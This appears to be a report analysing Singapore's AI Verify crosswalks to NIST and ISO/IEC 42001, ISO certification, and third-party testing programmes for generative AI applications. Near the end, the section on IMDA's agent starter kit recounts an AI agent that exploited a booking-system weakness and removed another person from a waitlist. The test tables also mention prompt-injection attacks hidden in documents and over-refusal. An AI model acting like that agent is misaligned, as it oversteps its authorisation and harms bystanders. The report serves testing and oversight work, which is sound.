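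The Profile's scope probably explains most of this. Its suggested actions mainly concern the four subjects that NIST's advisory working group concentrated on: governance, testing before launch, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (records of where a piece of text or an image came from and who has altered it). AI Verify's two checks on content provenance are mapped to 18 actions, while its checks on keeping old versions of source code are mapped to none. Still, one action describes what to put in an inventory of AI systems, including the versions of the underlying models, and check 3.1.1 on version control would provide that version information.

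The rule about technical tests also changed. AI Verify Foundation labels three items in the revised checklist as technical tests for generative AI, and the table matches them to 11 NIST actions. This was possible because the Profile, unlike the AI RMF of 2023, recommends particular kinds of testing, such as benchmarks and red-teaming.

For four actions, the table cites fairness checks that the checklist marks as applying only to traditional AI. One is check 7.7.1, on consulting affected communities about what fairness means. A bank that filled in the generative AI version of the checklist for its chatbot would have no answer to 7.7.1, even though the table is about generative AI.

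### Whether the pairs match

The table gives only codes and numbers, so a user has to open both documents to read the items it pairs. The quality of the pairings varies a great deal, as three examples from the Govern function show.

| NIST action | What NIST suggests | AI Verify items beside it | What those items cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-007 | A plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk | Safety 4.3.1 | A risk assessment, including a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable |
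| GV-1.3-002 | Minimum thresholds for performance or assurance, used to approve or refuse a launch | Safety 4.3.1 and Security 5.12.1 | The same risk assessment, and the management of risks from model updates |
| GV-3.2-001 | Independent evaluations, as thorough as the risks require | Accountability 9.1.1 | The organisation's AI policy, with regular reviews in proportion to the risks |

GV-1.3-007 is a good match for AI Verify. Both call for the same plan in almost the same words, so a company that has the plan could show it to both Singaporean and American customers.

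GV-1.3-002 is a poor match. Check 4.3.1 involves writing down which outcomes would be unacceptable and reviewing the model before it goes into use, but a company can do both without setting a minimum score. The check on model updates doesn't require one either. AI Verify has always left out this threshold, so a blank cell or a note that the match is partial would have been more accurate. Because all 212 cells are filled, a reader could easily conclude that AI Verify covers everything in the Profile.

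GV-3.2-001 is mapped to 9.1.1, but the two texts share little beyond the idea of proportion to risk. NIST calls for an independent evaluation of the system, whereas a company can satisfy 9.1.1 by having its own managers reread its policy every year. Check 4.3.1, which mentions independent evaluation, would have been a better match, as would 10.1.1, which requires reviewers who are separate from the people training and deploying the model.

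Elsewhere the table cites the wrong check although the right one exists. GV-1.6-002 is about exempting generative AI embedded in other software from a company's inventory of AI systems. The table maps it to Security 5.5.1, which covers tracking and protecting assets but not exemptions. Accountability 9.12.1 covers the exemptions and gives the same example of embedded software. GV-1.5-003 is about how long to keep test records. The table maps it to Safety 4.10.1, but the retention policy is in the next check, 4.10.2.

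These cases are few and were deliberately chosen, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the 212 pairs are wrong. But they are reason enough for a company to read both sides of a pair before relying on it.

### Nineteen actions and one tick

Accountability 9.10.1 appears unusually often in the table, beside 19 NIST actions, and is the only item beside 18 of them. It concerns feedback from people outside the development team, such as users, before and after a system goes live. The evidence for it is documentation that the organisation obtained and used this feedback.

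Suppose that a bank surveys 200 customers about its chatbot before launch, surveys them again six months later and changes some of the chatbot's answers as a result. It keeps the reports and ticks "Yes" for 9.10.1. Going by the table, it might think that it had dealt with all 19 actions. Among them are the following:

- set aside time and resources for outreach, feedback and ways for people to seek redress (GV-5.1-001);
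- keep tests of people's proficiency separate from tests of what the AI can do (MP-3.4-004);
- make sure that those who run feedback exercises are not developing the same model (MS-1.3-003);
- test with users whether the instructions are adequate (MS-2.8-004).

The two surveys would show that the bank spent some time on outreach. They would not show anything about the other three.

The full text of 9.10.1 matches the Profile better than its tick-box does. It contains about a dozen suggestions, several of which repeat the Profile almost word for word, including those on redress, user instructions and keeping developers out of the feedback exercise. IMDA appears to have gathered the Profile's scattered actions on feedback into a single check and then mapped each action to it. A company that did everything in the text of 9.10.1 would have covered most of the 19 actions. But a single "Yes" answers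 many questions at once, and a reader could find out which of them the company had in mind only from the comments box.

The mapping also lost some detail. NIST warns that proficiency tests must not be confused with capability tests, because a skilled user can make a weak system look good. 9.10.1 lists both as examples of feedback exercises without this warning.

The relationship labels that Scarfone and colleagues set out in NIST's mapping guidance would have helped here. If IMDA had labelled each of these 19 actions as part of 9.10.1, users would have known that doing one of them is not enough to satisfy the check.

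### Checklist numbers that moved

IMDA renumbered much of the checklist in 2025, and the 2023 table still has the old numbers. The current text has no 1.2.4, 3.14 or 10.2.3, so anyone who looks up those numbers from the table will at least notice that something is wrong.

Numbers that are still in use but whose meaning has changed are more dangerous. The 2023 table maps MANAGE 3, on risks from third parties, to entries that include Accountability 9.5. In the 2025 checklist, 9.5 covers internal roles, committees and incident reporting, while 9.3, 9.7 and 9.9 cover suppliers and their models. A compliance officer who used the old table with the new checklist could file internal committee minutes as evidence about a supplier, and nothing in either document would alert her to the mistake.

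The safety principle has also grown, from a last outcome of 4.6 in the 2023 table to 4.10 in the 2025 table. The four newest outcomes cover risks that nobody can yet measure, unlawful content, content provenance and the scientific quality of tests. They appear beside 37 of the 212 actions.

The table a company can use therefore depends on its system and its edition of the checklist. The toolkit still follows the 2023 checklist, so a bank that tests a credit-scoring model in it can use the 2023 table. If the bank moves the model to the 2025 checklist, no NIST table has the right numbers. A bank with a chatbot and the 2025 checklist can use the 2025 table.

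Six rows of the 2023 table cite a section 12, "Organisational Considerations", that is missing even from the June 2023 checklist. AI Verify has only 11 principles. The section was probably the material that FPF's guide to the table mentions as still being built into the testing tool. It was still in use in June 2024, when AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), the table for ISO/IEC 42001, cited items up to 12.7. The 2025 checklist again stops at principle 11.

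IMDA does not seem to have discarded section 12. In the 2023 table, items 12.1 to 12.6 each appear once, in the order of NIST's rows, as if someone had gone through the AI RMF and written a new item wherever AI Verify had a gap. The 2025 checklist contains six outcomes that closely follow the wording of AI RMF subcategories in those same six rows.

| Item in the 2023 table | NIST category | Likely successor in the 2025 checklist | Subject |
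|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1 | GOVERN 1 | Accountability 9.12 | Keeping an inventory of AI systems and giving them enough resources |
| 12.2 | MAP 1 | Accountability 9.2 | Documenting intended purposes, laws and norms |
| 12.3 | MAP 2 | Safety 4.10 | Scientific integrity of testing |
| 12.4 | MAP 5 | Accountability 9.10 | Regular engagement and feedback |
| 12.5 | MEASURE 3 | Safety 4.7 | Tracking risks that are hard to measure |
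| 12.6 | MANAGE 2 | Accountability 9.11 | Resources for managing risk, and alternatives to AI |

The ISO table supports the first row of this reconstruction. It matches 12.1 to the standard's controls on data, tools, computing and staff, which are the resources listed in 9.12.

If this is right, IMDA used the mapping to find subjects that NIST covered and AI Verify did not, then added them to Singapore's checklist largely in NIST's words. This helps companies, because a completed AI Verify checklist now covers more of the American guidance than it did in 2022. It also makes the close matches weak evidence that the two governments independently reached the same view of good practice. For example, Outcome 9.10, whose only check is listed beside 19 NIST actions, is close to NIST's own text.

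### NIST's unfinished revision

The NIST side of the tables may soon change as well. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (NIST, 2023) now carries a notice that a revised version is in progress. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. A March briefing by NIST (2026) still listed this among the agency's tasks.

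The new version had not appeared by autumn 2026. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the framework's main page, describes version 1.0 as "being revised" and gives the July 2024 text of the Profile as current. The only new document it mentions is an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name, with the concept note beneath it.

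The instruction would affect at least one whole row of the 2023 table. GOVERN 3 covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and the table lists 11 AI Verify entries against it. If NIST deletes or rewrites the category, those entries will lose their counterpart, but the checks will remain in Singapore's checklist. MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental effects of AI, could also change. The 2025 table maps all four of its actions to the checklist's only item on the environment.

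The White House instruction names the AI RMF but not the Profile, so the 2025 table may last longer. But the Profile could change for other reasons. NIST wrote it under a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and promised that later versions would add risks and actions. NIST also left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, an exclusion that has quickly become dated since July 2024, given how much AI agents now do without supervision.

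Nobody has updated either Singapore table, and NIST's crosswalk list has only one version of each. Updates are possible, since the same list includes an August 2025 revision of the crosswalk to the risk-management standard ISO/IEC 23894, beside the version it replaced. Even simply replacing the old AI Verify numbers in the 2023 table would help, and IMDA could do this without waiting for NIST.

### What a company cannot claim

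MDDI wrote in 2023 that the crosswalk would help companies "meet the requirements within both frameworks", though neither framework imposes legal requirements. The introduction to the 2025 table instead refers to aligning with American and Singaporean "recommendations".

AI Verify can't lead to a NIST certificate because none exists. According to AI Verify Foundation, the summary report that a company generates with the checklist software shows the company's alignment with AI Verify. The company itself would have to add any statement about NIST and be ready to defend it.

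A **safe harbour** is a legal rule that removes or reduces a company's liability if the company has followed a stated practice. The crosswalks do not provide one. The 2025 checklist ends with a disclaimer that it is not an authoritative statement of the law and that IMDA is not responsible for losses from relying on it. If the lender's model discriminated unlawfully, the lender's lawyers could use the completed checklist to argue that the lender had been careful, but the table would not bind any court.

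Neither Singapore nor the United States has promised to treat a company's work under one framework as work done under the other. The crosswalks therefore differ from Singapore's agreement with South Korea on device security labels, which provides mutual recognition. FPF hoped the 2023 crosswalk would lead to the frameworks being used interchangeably across borders. That would require a further agreement and probably pass marks.

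The tables help staff at an American bank more quickly find the pages of a Singaporean supplier's AI Verify report that relate to each part of NIST's guidance. The bank is free to accept such a report, as it was before October 2023.

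## How AI Verify was mapped to ISO/IEC 42001

In June 2024, the AI Verify Foundation published a table that matches AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Companies could gain more from this table than from the NIST ones, because they can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001 but not against NIST's guidance. However, the table covers only the controls in the standard's Annex A, while a certification auditor also examines clauses 4 to 10 of the main text.

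### Nine groups of controls

A control is a measure an organisation uses to manage its AI, such as a policy or an event log. Annex A has 38 controls in nine groups, numbered A.2 to A.10. The Foundation's table lists the title of each control and, beside each group, the numbers of the corresponding AI Verify items.

| Group | What it covers | Controls | AI Verify items matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 | AI policies | 3 | 1 |
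| A.3 | Internal roles and reporting of concerns | 2 | 4 |
| A.4 | Resources | 5 | 1 |
| A.5 | Assessing effects on people and society | 4 | 3 |
| A.6 | The AI system life cycle | 9 | 52 |
| A.7 | Data | 5 | 5 |
| A.8 | Information for users and others | 4 | 5 |
| A.9 | Responsible use | 3 | 1 |
| A.10 | Suppliers and customers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **38** | **75** |

The last column counts every outcome in a range, so "Security 5.2-5.4" counts as three. A few items appear in more than one group. A.6 has more than two-thirds of the entries because it covers nearly all the work on a system, from design to monitoring, which AI Verify spreads over fairness, security, robustness and other principles.

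### A crowded row and a thin one

The Foundation divides A.6 into two rows. The first contains two controls, on objectives and processes for responsible development, and lists 21 AI Verify outcomes. The second contains seven controls, on topics ranging from the system's specification to its event logs, and lists 31 outcomes.

Suppose the lender's compliance officer wants to know which of her AI Verify documents would help with control A.6.2.8, on event logs. The row lists 31 outcomes on reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability and human oversight, but doesn't indicate which concern logs, so she would have to read them all. IMDA's 2025 table for NIST's Generative AI Profile avoids this problem by matching one action at a time.

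The match for A.4 is one of the closest in the table, even though the table pairs all five of its controls with a single item, "Organisational Considerations 12.1". The controls cover the documentation of resources in general, then data, tools, computing and staff. The item's likely successor in the 2025 checklist, outcome 9.12, names the same four kinds of resource in the same order. The rest of the outcome closely follows NIST's GOVERN 1.6, on keeping an inventory of AI systems, so IMDA seems to have inserted ISO's list into NIST's sentence. NIST's separate crosswalk from the AI RMF to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 pairs GOVERN 1.6 with exactly these five controls.

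Even so, a single "Yes" to 9.12.1 covers five controls. The evidence for 9.12.1 is a document showing that the company has considered its resources and risk priorities. A lender could reasonably answer "Yes" if its document listed all its datasets and servers but had only one vague line about staff. An auditor would check the staff control separately and might not be satisfied.

The Foundation may have written another item, 12.7, specially for this mapping. The 2023 NIST table does not use it, while the ISO mapping matches it to the three controls on AI policy. Check 9.1.1 in the 2025 checklist covers the same subject.

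### Numbers that lead nowhere

Three groups of controls (A.2, A.4 and A.9) are mapped only to the missing section 12. A company with the June 2023 or the 2025 checklist therefore can't look up the matching entries for their 11 controls, out of 38 in total, although the 2025 checklist covers much of the same material under other numbers.

The 2025 renumbering affects this table too. Accountability 9.3, one of the items the table cites for internal roles, is now about suppliers. The table also stops at Transparency 1.5, while the current checklist includes outcome 1.6, on giving outsiders a way to report harm from an AI system. That outcome would suit control A.8.3, "External reporting", well.

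At least one pairing looks doubtful even by the old numbering. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements* (2024) reproduces the checks as worded that January, when check 3.2.1 was about verifying data quality. The obvious match is control A.7.4, "Quality of data for AI systems". If the Foundation was still using that edition in June, it listed 3.2 only under the life cycle and not in the data row.

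The AI Verify Foundation still advertises the mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 beside the 2025 checklist, but the table it offers has the 2024 numbers.

### What an auditor also examines

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements for the management system. An organisation must meet all of them, but it can leave out an Annex A control if it justifies the decision. The Foundation accurately describes its table as a mapping of controls, but the table has no note about the missing clauses.

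A crosswalk can include ISO/IEC 42001's clauses. The one on NIST's site matches the AI RMF's call for executives to take responsibility for AI risk to the clauses on leadership and management review. It also matches the call for independent assessors to the clause on internal audit. AI Verify is harder to map this way because a company fills in the checklist for one AI system, while the clauses concern the organisation.

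Suppose the lender has answered "Yes" to every check in the 2025 checklist for its loan-screening model and has good documents to support each answer. It has never had a management system certified, and it now applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

| Clause | What the auditor looks for | What the lender can show |
|---|---|---|
| 4, context | Which AI systems and business units the management system covers, and who has an interest in them | A report on one model |
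| 5, leadership | Commitment from top management, an AI policy, assigned roles | The policy and the roles |
| 6, planning | Assessment and treatment of AI risks, assessment of impacts, objectives | A risk assessment for the loan model |
| 7, support | Resources, competent staff, control of documents | A list of resources, and guides for those who oversee the model |
| 8, operation | Risk and impact assessments repeated on schedule and acted on | Regular monitoring of the loan model |
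| 9, performance evaluation | Internal audits and management reviews of the whole system | Reviews of the loan model |
| 10, improvement | Correction of failures in how the organisation manages AI | A process for reporting incidents |

The lender has useful material for clauses 5 to 8, where AI Verify helps more than the table indicates, but little for clauses 4, 9 and 10. Some of the missing documents are quick to write. SIS Certifications' *Documentation required for ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certifications* (2024), a certifier's list for applicants, begins with a manual, a list of interested parties, a statement of scope and a written commitment from top management. Internal audits and management reviews take longer because the lender must first run the management system for a while.

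Another ISO certificate would probably help more than AI Verify here. ISO's management-system standards share the same clause structure, so a company certified for information security already has internal audits and management reviews that it can extend to AI. The Singaporean technology firm WPH Digital followed this route, obtaining ISO/IEC 42001 certification in February 2026 when it already held certificates for information security, IT service management and quality, according to EnterpriseSG (2026), the government agency for business development. Even without an AI Verify report, a company with such certificates might be closer to ISO/IEC 42001 certification than the lender.

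### How its standing differs from the NIST tables

The mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 should stay accurate for longer than the mapping to the AI RMF, because ISO/IEC 42001 is finished and NIST is rewriting the AI RMF. Singapore Standards eShop's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) lists the 51-page standard as current. However, the ISO mapping is less convenient to use, because a company has to buy the standard to read the details behind the control titles in the Foundation's table, while NIST's documents are free.

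Singapore wrote this crosswalk without help from another government. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* calls the 2023 NIST crosswalk a "joint effort" with the United States, but it presents the ISO crosswalk as Singapore's own demonstration of "international alignment". In a statement beside it, Wael William Diab, the chair of SC 42, says the mapping shows Singapore's "strong support in advancing global harmonisation" and that more countries are using ISO/IEC 42001.

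This endorses the standard at least as much as Singapore's effort. Diab does not say that SC 42 checked the pairs, or that a company with AI Verify evidence meets any requirement. He has remained on good terms with the project and gave a keynote at the AI Verify Foundation's conference in Singapore in April 2026, according to the Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange*.

The Foundation makes the stronger claim that organisations can use the toolkit to "practically demonstrate alignment" with the standard, "without onerous cost". A company is free to say that it is aligned with ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF, but a certificate is a statement by someone else that the company conforms to the ISO standard, and none of the 75 entries in the table provides one.

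The two crosswalks also place some subjects differently. The table on NIST's site matches NIST's item on fairness and bias to two controls on impact assessment, A.5.4 and A.5.5. The Foundation matches all nine of its fairness outcomes to A.6 and none to A.5. Both choices are defensible. A lender, for example, deals with unfairness when it designs a model and again when it assesses the model's effect on applicants. But a company that used both tables to sort its evidence would file the same fairness test under both A.5 and A.6.

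### How a company gets certified in Singapore

A certifier, usually a private firm, audits companies and issues certificates. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. In Singapore, that body is the Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC), which EnterpriseSG manages.

The Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC) opened its accreditation programme for AI management systems on 17 February 2025. According to its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025), SAC would assess certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems, and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. ISO and IEC published the finished ISO/IEC 42006 that July. SAC's *Management System Certification Bodies* describes how assessors review the certifier's documents, visit its office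 and watch its auditors at work on a client's premises.

Singapore launched its own edition of the standard, SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024, on the same day as the programme, according to the SUTD university notice *Launch of Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). Singapore was early compared with other countries. Japan had no accredited certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 until January 2026, when TÜV Rheinland became the first (TÜV Rheinland, 2026).

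The first certificate came within days. On 21 February 2025, the Swiss inspection company SGS announced that it had certified Changi Airport Group under SAC's accreditation. As SGS's *Confirming Changi Airport’s Dedication to Safe and Secure AI* (2025) explains, the certificate covers five applications:

- a forecast of how much each customer will spend over time;
- a product recommender;
- a predictor of who is likely to buy;
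- a search tool based on generative AI;
- an estimate of the number of transferring passengers.

The certificate doesn't cover any other AI at the airport, and most of these five are about selling things. SGS nevertheless says the certificate proves Changi's "commitment to safe and secure artificial intelligence". Customers should read the scope of such a certificate before relying on it.

### How many certifiers and certificates there are

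Neither the Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC) nor EnterpriseSG seems to publish the total number of certificates, and public information about the certifiers is incomplete. SGS is the only certifier that has clearly issued a certificate under SAC's programme. SAC's *CAB Status Update* lists 15 new accreditations between July and late September 2026, none of them for AI management systems.

Counting the certifiers SAC accredits would not be enough, because a Singaporean company can use a certifier with foreign accreditation. BSI, the British firm that certified WPH Digital, lists American, British and Dutch accreditors but not SAC (BSI, 2026). SGS says it has both SAC and American accreditation for the standard (SGS, 2025).

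Certified companies in Singapore include Changi Airport Group, WPH Digital and Cedars Digital, a sustainability technology firm that announced its SGS certificate in June 2026. Cedars Digital (2026) says Deloitte advised it. There are certainly more, since EnterpriseSG calls WPH only "one of the first" AI and digital service providers in the country to be certified. There are probably not many, since BSI wrote in April 2026 that only a small number of organisations had been certified.

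ISO's annual international survey for 2024, as reproduced in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), lists 96,709 certificates for information security but has no entry for ISO/IEC 42001.

EnterpriseSG offers some evidence that customers care about the certificate. WPH reported about 30% more enquiries about its AI business after certification, particularly from organisations in regulated fields. This is the company's own figure, covers only a few months and comes from a time when demand for AI was growing anyway. The experience of Handshakes, a Singaporean data company, is perhaps more telling. It found that its security certificates might not let it charge more, but that it could lose a deal without them. If buyers come to treat AI certificates the same way, companies will have a reason, which AI Verify has not so far given them, to pay for certification.

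### Whether certifiers accept AI Verify evidence

No certifier appears to have said publicly that it does. Neither SAC's launch notice nor SGS's account of the Changi certificate mentions AI Verify. EnterpriseSG's profile of WPH lists six certifications and marks, none of which is AI Verify.

One reason may be that different agencies run the two projects. IMDA is responsible for AI Verify, while EnterpriseSG leads the adoption of ISO/IEC 42001. Their joint release, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (EnterpriseSG, 2026), presents AI Verify as groundwork for a proposed testing standard and mentions the ISO/IEC 42001 programme separately. However, IMDA also promotes ISO/IEC 42001. In November 2025, it helped lead a workshop on the standard for government agencies with RIMAS, an association of risk managers.

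An auditor can use documents a company prepared for AI Verify without having a policy on AI Verify itself. If the lender hands over its AI policy, its risk assessment and its records of where the training data came from, the auditor will judge them as she would any other documents. The lender saves the time it would have spent writing them, but the audit takes just as much work, because she can't rely on a "Yes" in the checklist by itself and still has to examine each document against the standard.

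Nobody has published an estimate of how much preparation the table saves. IMDA could find out fairly cheaply by following one company with a complete AI Verify file through a certification audit and recording which documents the auditor accepted or sent back, and which the company had to write from scratch.

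## How Singapore moved from self-assessment to third-party testing

A company that uses AI Verify usually assesses its own system. In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began pairing companies with outside firms that test AI products. They then produced two guides to this kind of testing, and in October 2026 the Foundation accredited its first testing firms. All of this is voluntary, and the company that owns the product still decides which risks to test for and who sees the scores.

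### Seventeen applications and 16 testing firms

The Global AI Assurance Pilot began at the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025), and ran until May 2025. It brought together 16 specialist testers and 17 "deployers", organisations with a generative AI application in use or close to launch. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) states that about half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including the United States, Britain and Germany. Some deployers and testers paired up on their own, and the Foundation matched the others.

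The rules required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it. A model that is good enough for a staff helpdesk may be dangerous in a clinic, and an application can also fail where the model connects to a company's records and software. The risks therefore varied widely, as six of the pairings show.

| Deployer | Application | Tester | What the tester looked for |
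|---|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport Group | Chatbot for passengers | Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Harmful content, made-up answers and refusals of reasonable questions |
| Standard Chartered | Drafts of emails to wealth-management clients | PwC | Invented or contradictory statements, and drafts that vary when the input is the same |
| MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Fairly | Different selection rates by sex, race and the two combined |
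| NCS | Rewriting of software code | Parasoft | Breaches of NCS's security and coding rules |
| Fourtitude | Customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities | AIDX | Content that offends religious, cultural or racial sensitivities in Malaysia |
| CheckMate | Checks on suspected scams | Advai | Attacks that make it label a fraudulent message as genuine |

Twelve of the 17 applications were for an organisation's own staff, and 12 kept a person in the loop. Inaccuracy was the most common concern, and at least 15 deployers made it a priority. Only five pairs used standard benchmarks, mostly for general risks such as toxic content, because no public benchmark contains questions about a particular bank's internal documents.

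The tests were fairly small. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens of thousands or more. Many pairs spent a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, much of it deciding what to test.

### A hospital's report summariser

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, had built an application that summarises a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory's report on any tissue removed. It also recommends when the patient should have another colonoscopy, following American guidelines. The application uses a version of Anthropic's Claude on a government platform called PAIR. A wrong recommendation could harm a patient and expose the hospital to legal claims. The hospital also wanted to use the application widely without having staff check every summary.

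It already scored the summaries automatically with a popular open-source tool, but did not know whether the scores matched expert judgement. Such a general score may give every fact equal weight, so a summary with the wrong number of polyps could score well even though a doctor would reject it.

The tester, a consulting firm called SoftServe, split the application's job into two steps. The application must first extract eight facts from the reports, such as the number and size of the polyps, and then make the recommendation that follows from them. SoftServe wrote the guidelines as rules in ordinary Python code, which could work out the correct recommendation from any set of facts. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes the five tests SoftServe designed.

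| Test | What SoftServe checked |
|---|---|
| A | The application's eight facts against those in the experts' answers |
| B | The application's recommendation against the experts' |
| C | Whether the facts fit together (if there are no adenomas, a type of polyp, there can be no "largest adenoma") |
| D | Whether the application's recommendation follows from its own facts under the guidelines |
| E | Whether the experts' answers are consistent |

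SoftServe ran the first four tests on about 100 anonymised reports. The work took around 30 hours of the two teams' time. SoftServe didn't get as far as test E in the pilot, so the other tests could have counted a correct answer as wrong if the experts had made a mistake.

The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential but published some findings, including that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. For example, the guidelines advise another colonoscopy in three years if an adenoma is at least 10 mm across or contains villous tissue. An application that misread a 12 mm villous adenoma as 8 mm would still recommend three years. Test B would pass this answer, but test A would catch the wrong size. The same mistake might matter for a patient whose adenoma is large but not villous.

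In a few cases the test was wrong because SoftServe's Python rules did not cover some unusual combinations of facts. SoftServe also found that extracting one fact at a time seemed much more accurate than asking for all eight at once. This comparison is weak because SoftServe appears to have extracted facts one at a time from the experts' answers but all at once from the original reports.

A hundred reports are enough to find common faults but too few to justify removing the human check. An application that made a mistake in 3% of reports would still have about a 5% chance of making none in a test of 100. SoftServe suggested that a future test might need 1,000 examples. It also proposed that the application show the passage behind each fact and send cases to a person when its confidence was low.

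### What the pilot taught about testing

The hospital was unusual in having suitable historical records, as 13 of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or making test data. Resaro, a Singapore testing firm, had no real client data when it tested an assistant for bank staff who investigate suspected money laundering. It created 400 synthetic cases, a quarter of them in Mandarin and another quarter with deliberate errors such as negative ages. It also wrote 300 questions for the assistant's chatbot, including some requests for forbidden data. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025), this took about 120 hours of Resaro's time and 30 hours from the assistant's maker, Tookitaki, but direct costs were only about S$290.

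The Foundation also recommends caution when using language models as judges. Most pairs used one to grade an application's answers, because people cannot read thousands of them. The grades depend heavily on the judge's instructions. If a summary adds that a patient smokes and the original report doesn't mention smoking, a judge told to look for contradictions will pass the summary, while one told to check that the report supports each claim will fail it. Developers call both measures "faithfulness". Most of the pilot's testers had people check a sample of the judge's grades.

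One piece of published advice is wrong. In a guest article in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are needed to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence. If each prompt has an independent 0.01% chance of causing a failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

A 99.99% chance of detecting a rare failure requires about 92,000 prompts. With 300 prompts, closer to the size of most tests in the pilot, the chance is 3%, so a company that passes learns very little about rare failures.

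IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see any of the results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, and several testers were also worried about revealing their methods. As a result, the pilot produced public evidence about how to test applications but almost none about how good the 17 applications were. However, *AI Verify Foundation*, a page by the participant Unique, reports that about 200 tests led the company to adjust the search and prompts of its investment research assistant.

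### The sandbox that followed

The Foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. News reports sometimes confuse the two. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) gives February 2025 as the sandbox's launch date, while OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) distinguishes the sandbox from the pilot.

In May 2026, GovInsider reported that the sandbox had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors since February 2025. If that total includes the pilot's 17, as the start date suggests, companies had tested only 13 more in the ten months after the pilot became permanent. The newer cases include AI agents, which the pilot barely covered.

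In this sandbox, the Foundation introduces a deployer to possible testers, and the deployer chooses one after commercial discussions. The deployer and tester then have up to three months to do the tests and write a case study. Unlike many schemes called sandboxes, it is neither a relaxation of a regulator's rules for an experiment nor a closed software environment. Each application must add something new to what IMDA and the Foundation know, such as a new type of risk or industry, so the 30 applications are not a representative sample of AI products in use.

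The sandbox keeps test results confidential, as the pilot did. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), IMDA and other regulators see results only if a participant asks to share them. Regulators can observe unless a participant refuses to involve them, and the sandbox gives no certificate or regulatory approval. The published case study is supposed to explain how the participants decided what counted as a good result, without giving the results. A bank considering a supplier's chatbot could therefore learn which tests the supplier ran, but would have to ask the supplier for the scores.

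Testers can charge for their work. In 2025, IMDA and the Foundation planned to pay part of the fees that deployers owed, with a preference for testing done in Singapore. Their stated aims include better standards and a "viable AI assurance market".

### The starter kit for language-model applications

IMDA put some of the pilot's lessons into a guide, the Starter Kit. It consulted on a draft for four weeks, until 25 June 2025, The Straits Times reported. The draft covered four risks. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA released version 1.0 in January 2026 and added a fifth risk, bias in decision-making. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the whole application first and then its parts, particularly if the results are disappointing.

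| Risk | Tests on the whole application | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Whether it answers correctly on its own subject and avoids inventing answers on others | The search that finds documents for the model |
| Bias in decision-making | Whether results differ between groups, or change when only a personal attribute changes | The model, its standing instructions and input filters |
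| Undesirable content | What harmful content it produces, how easily, and whether it refuses harmless requests | Filters and standing instructions |
| Data leakage | What sensitive data it reveals, how easily, and whether it is too cautious to be useful | Filters and standing instructions |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Whether it resists attacks typed by a user or hidden in a document it reads | Filters and standing instructions |

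The two tests for bias can give different answers. If a recruitment tool shortlists 50% of men and 40% of women, a comparison between groups shows the gap. In the second test, the tester changes only the applicant's sex on individual CVs. If the tool's decisions stay the same, it is probably not reacting to sex directly, but it could still be penalising something more common among women, such as a career break. A company that ran only the second test would miss this.

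The kit has three steps: identify the relevant risks, test for them and assess the results. In the first step, the company also sets thresholds, which IMDA compares to a pass mark. As with AI Verify, IMDA sets no universal threshold. But a company that follows the kit has to decide what score is good enough before it sees the results, which gives an outside tester a number to test against. The company can still choose a lenient threshold.

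IMDA also recommends some ready-made benchmarks and was developing others on general facts about Singapore, its law, and content that is harmful in the local context. It recommends none for bias or data leakage, since these depend on the decision the application makes and the data it can access. Companies have to design those tests themselves or hire someone who can.

### Why agents need a different kit

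On 14 October 2026, IMDA released a second guide, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. An agent's final answer may show little about the steps that led to it.

*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an Australian case that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, used to illustrate this. A user asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who read only a final message about the booking could easily have passed the agent, but a log of its actions would show the removal.

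The kit sets out four steps, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026):

1. identify the risks;
2. design the tests;
3. analyse the results and the agent's logs;
4. keep monitoring the agent and test it again.

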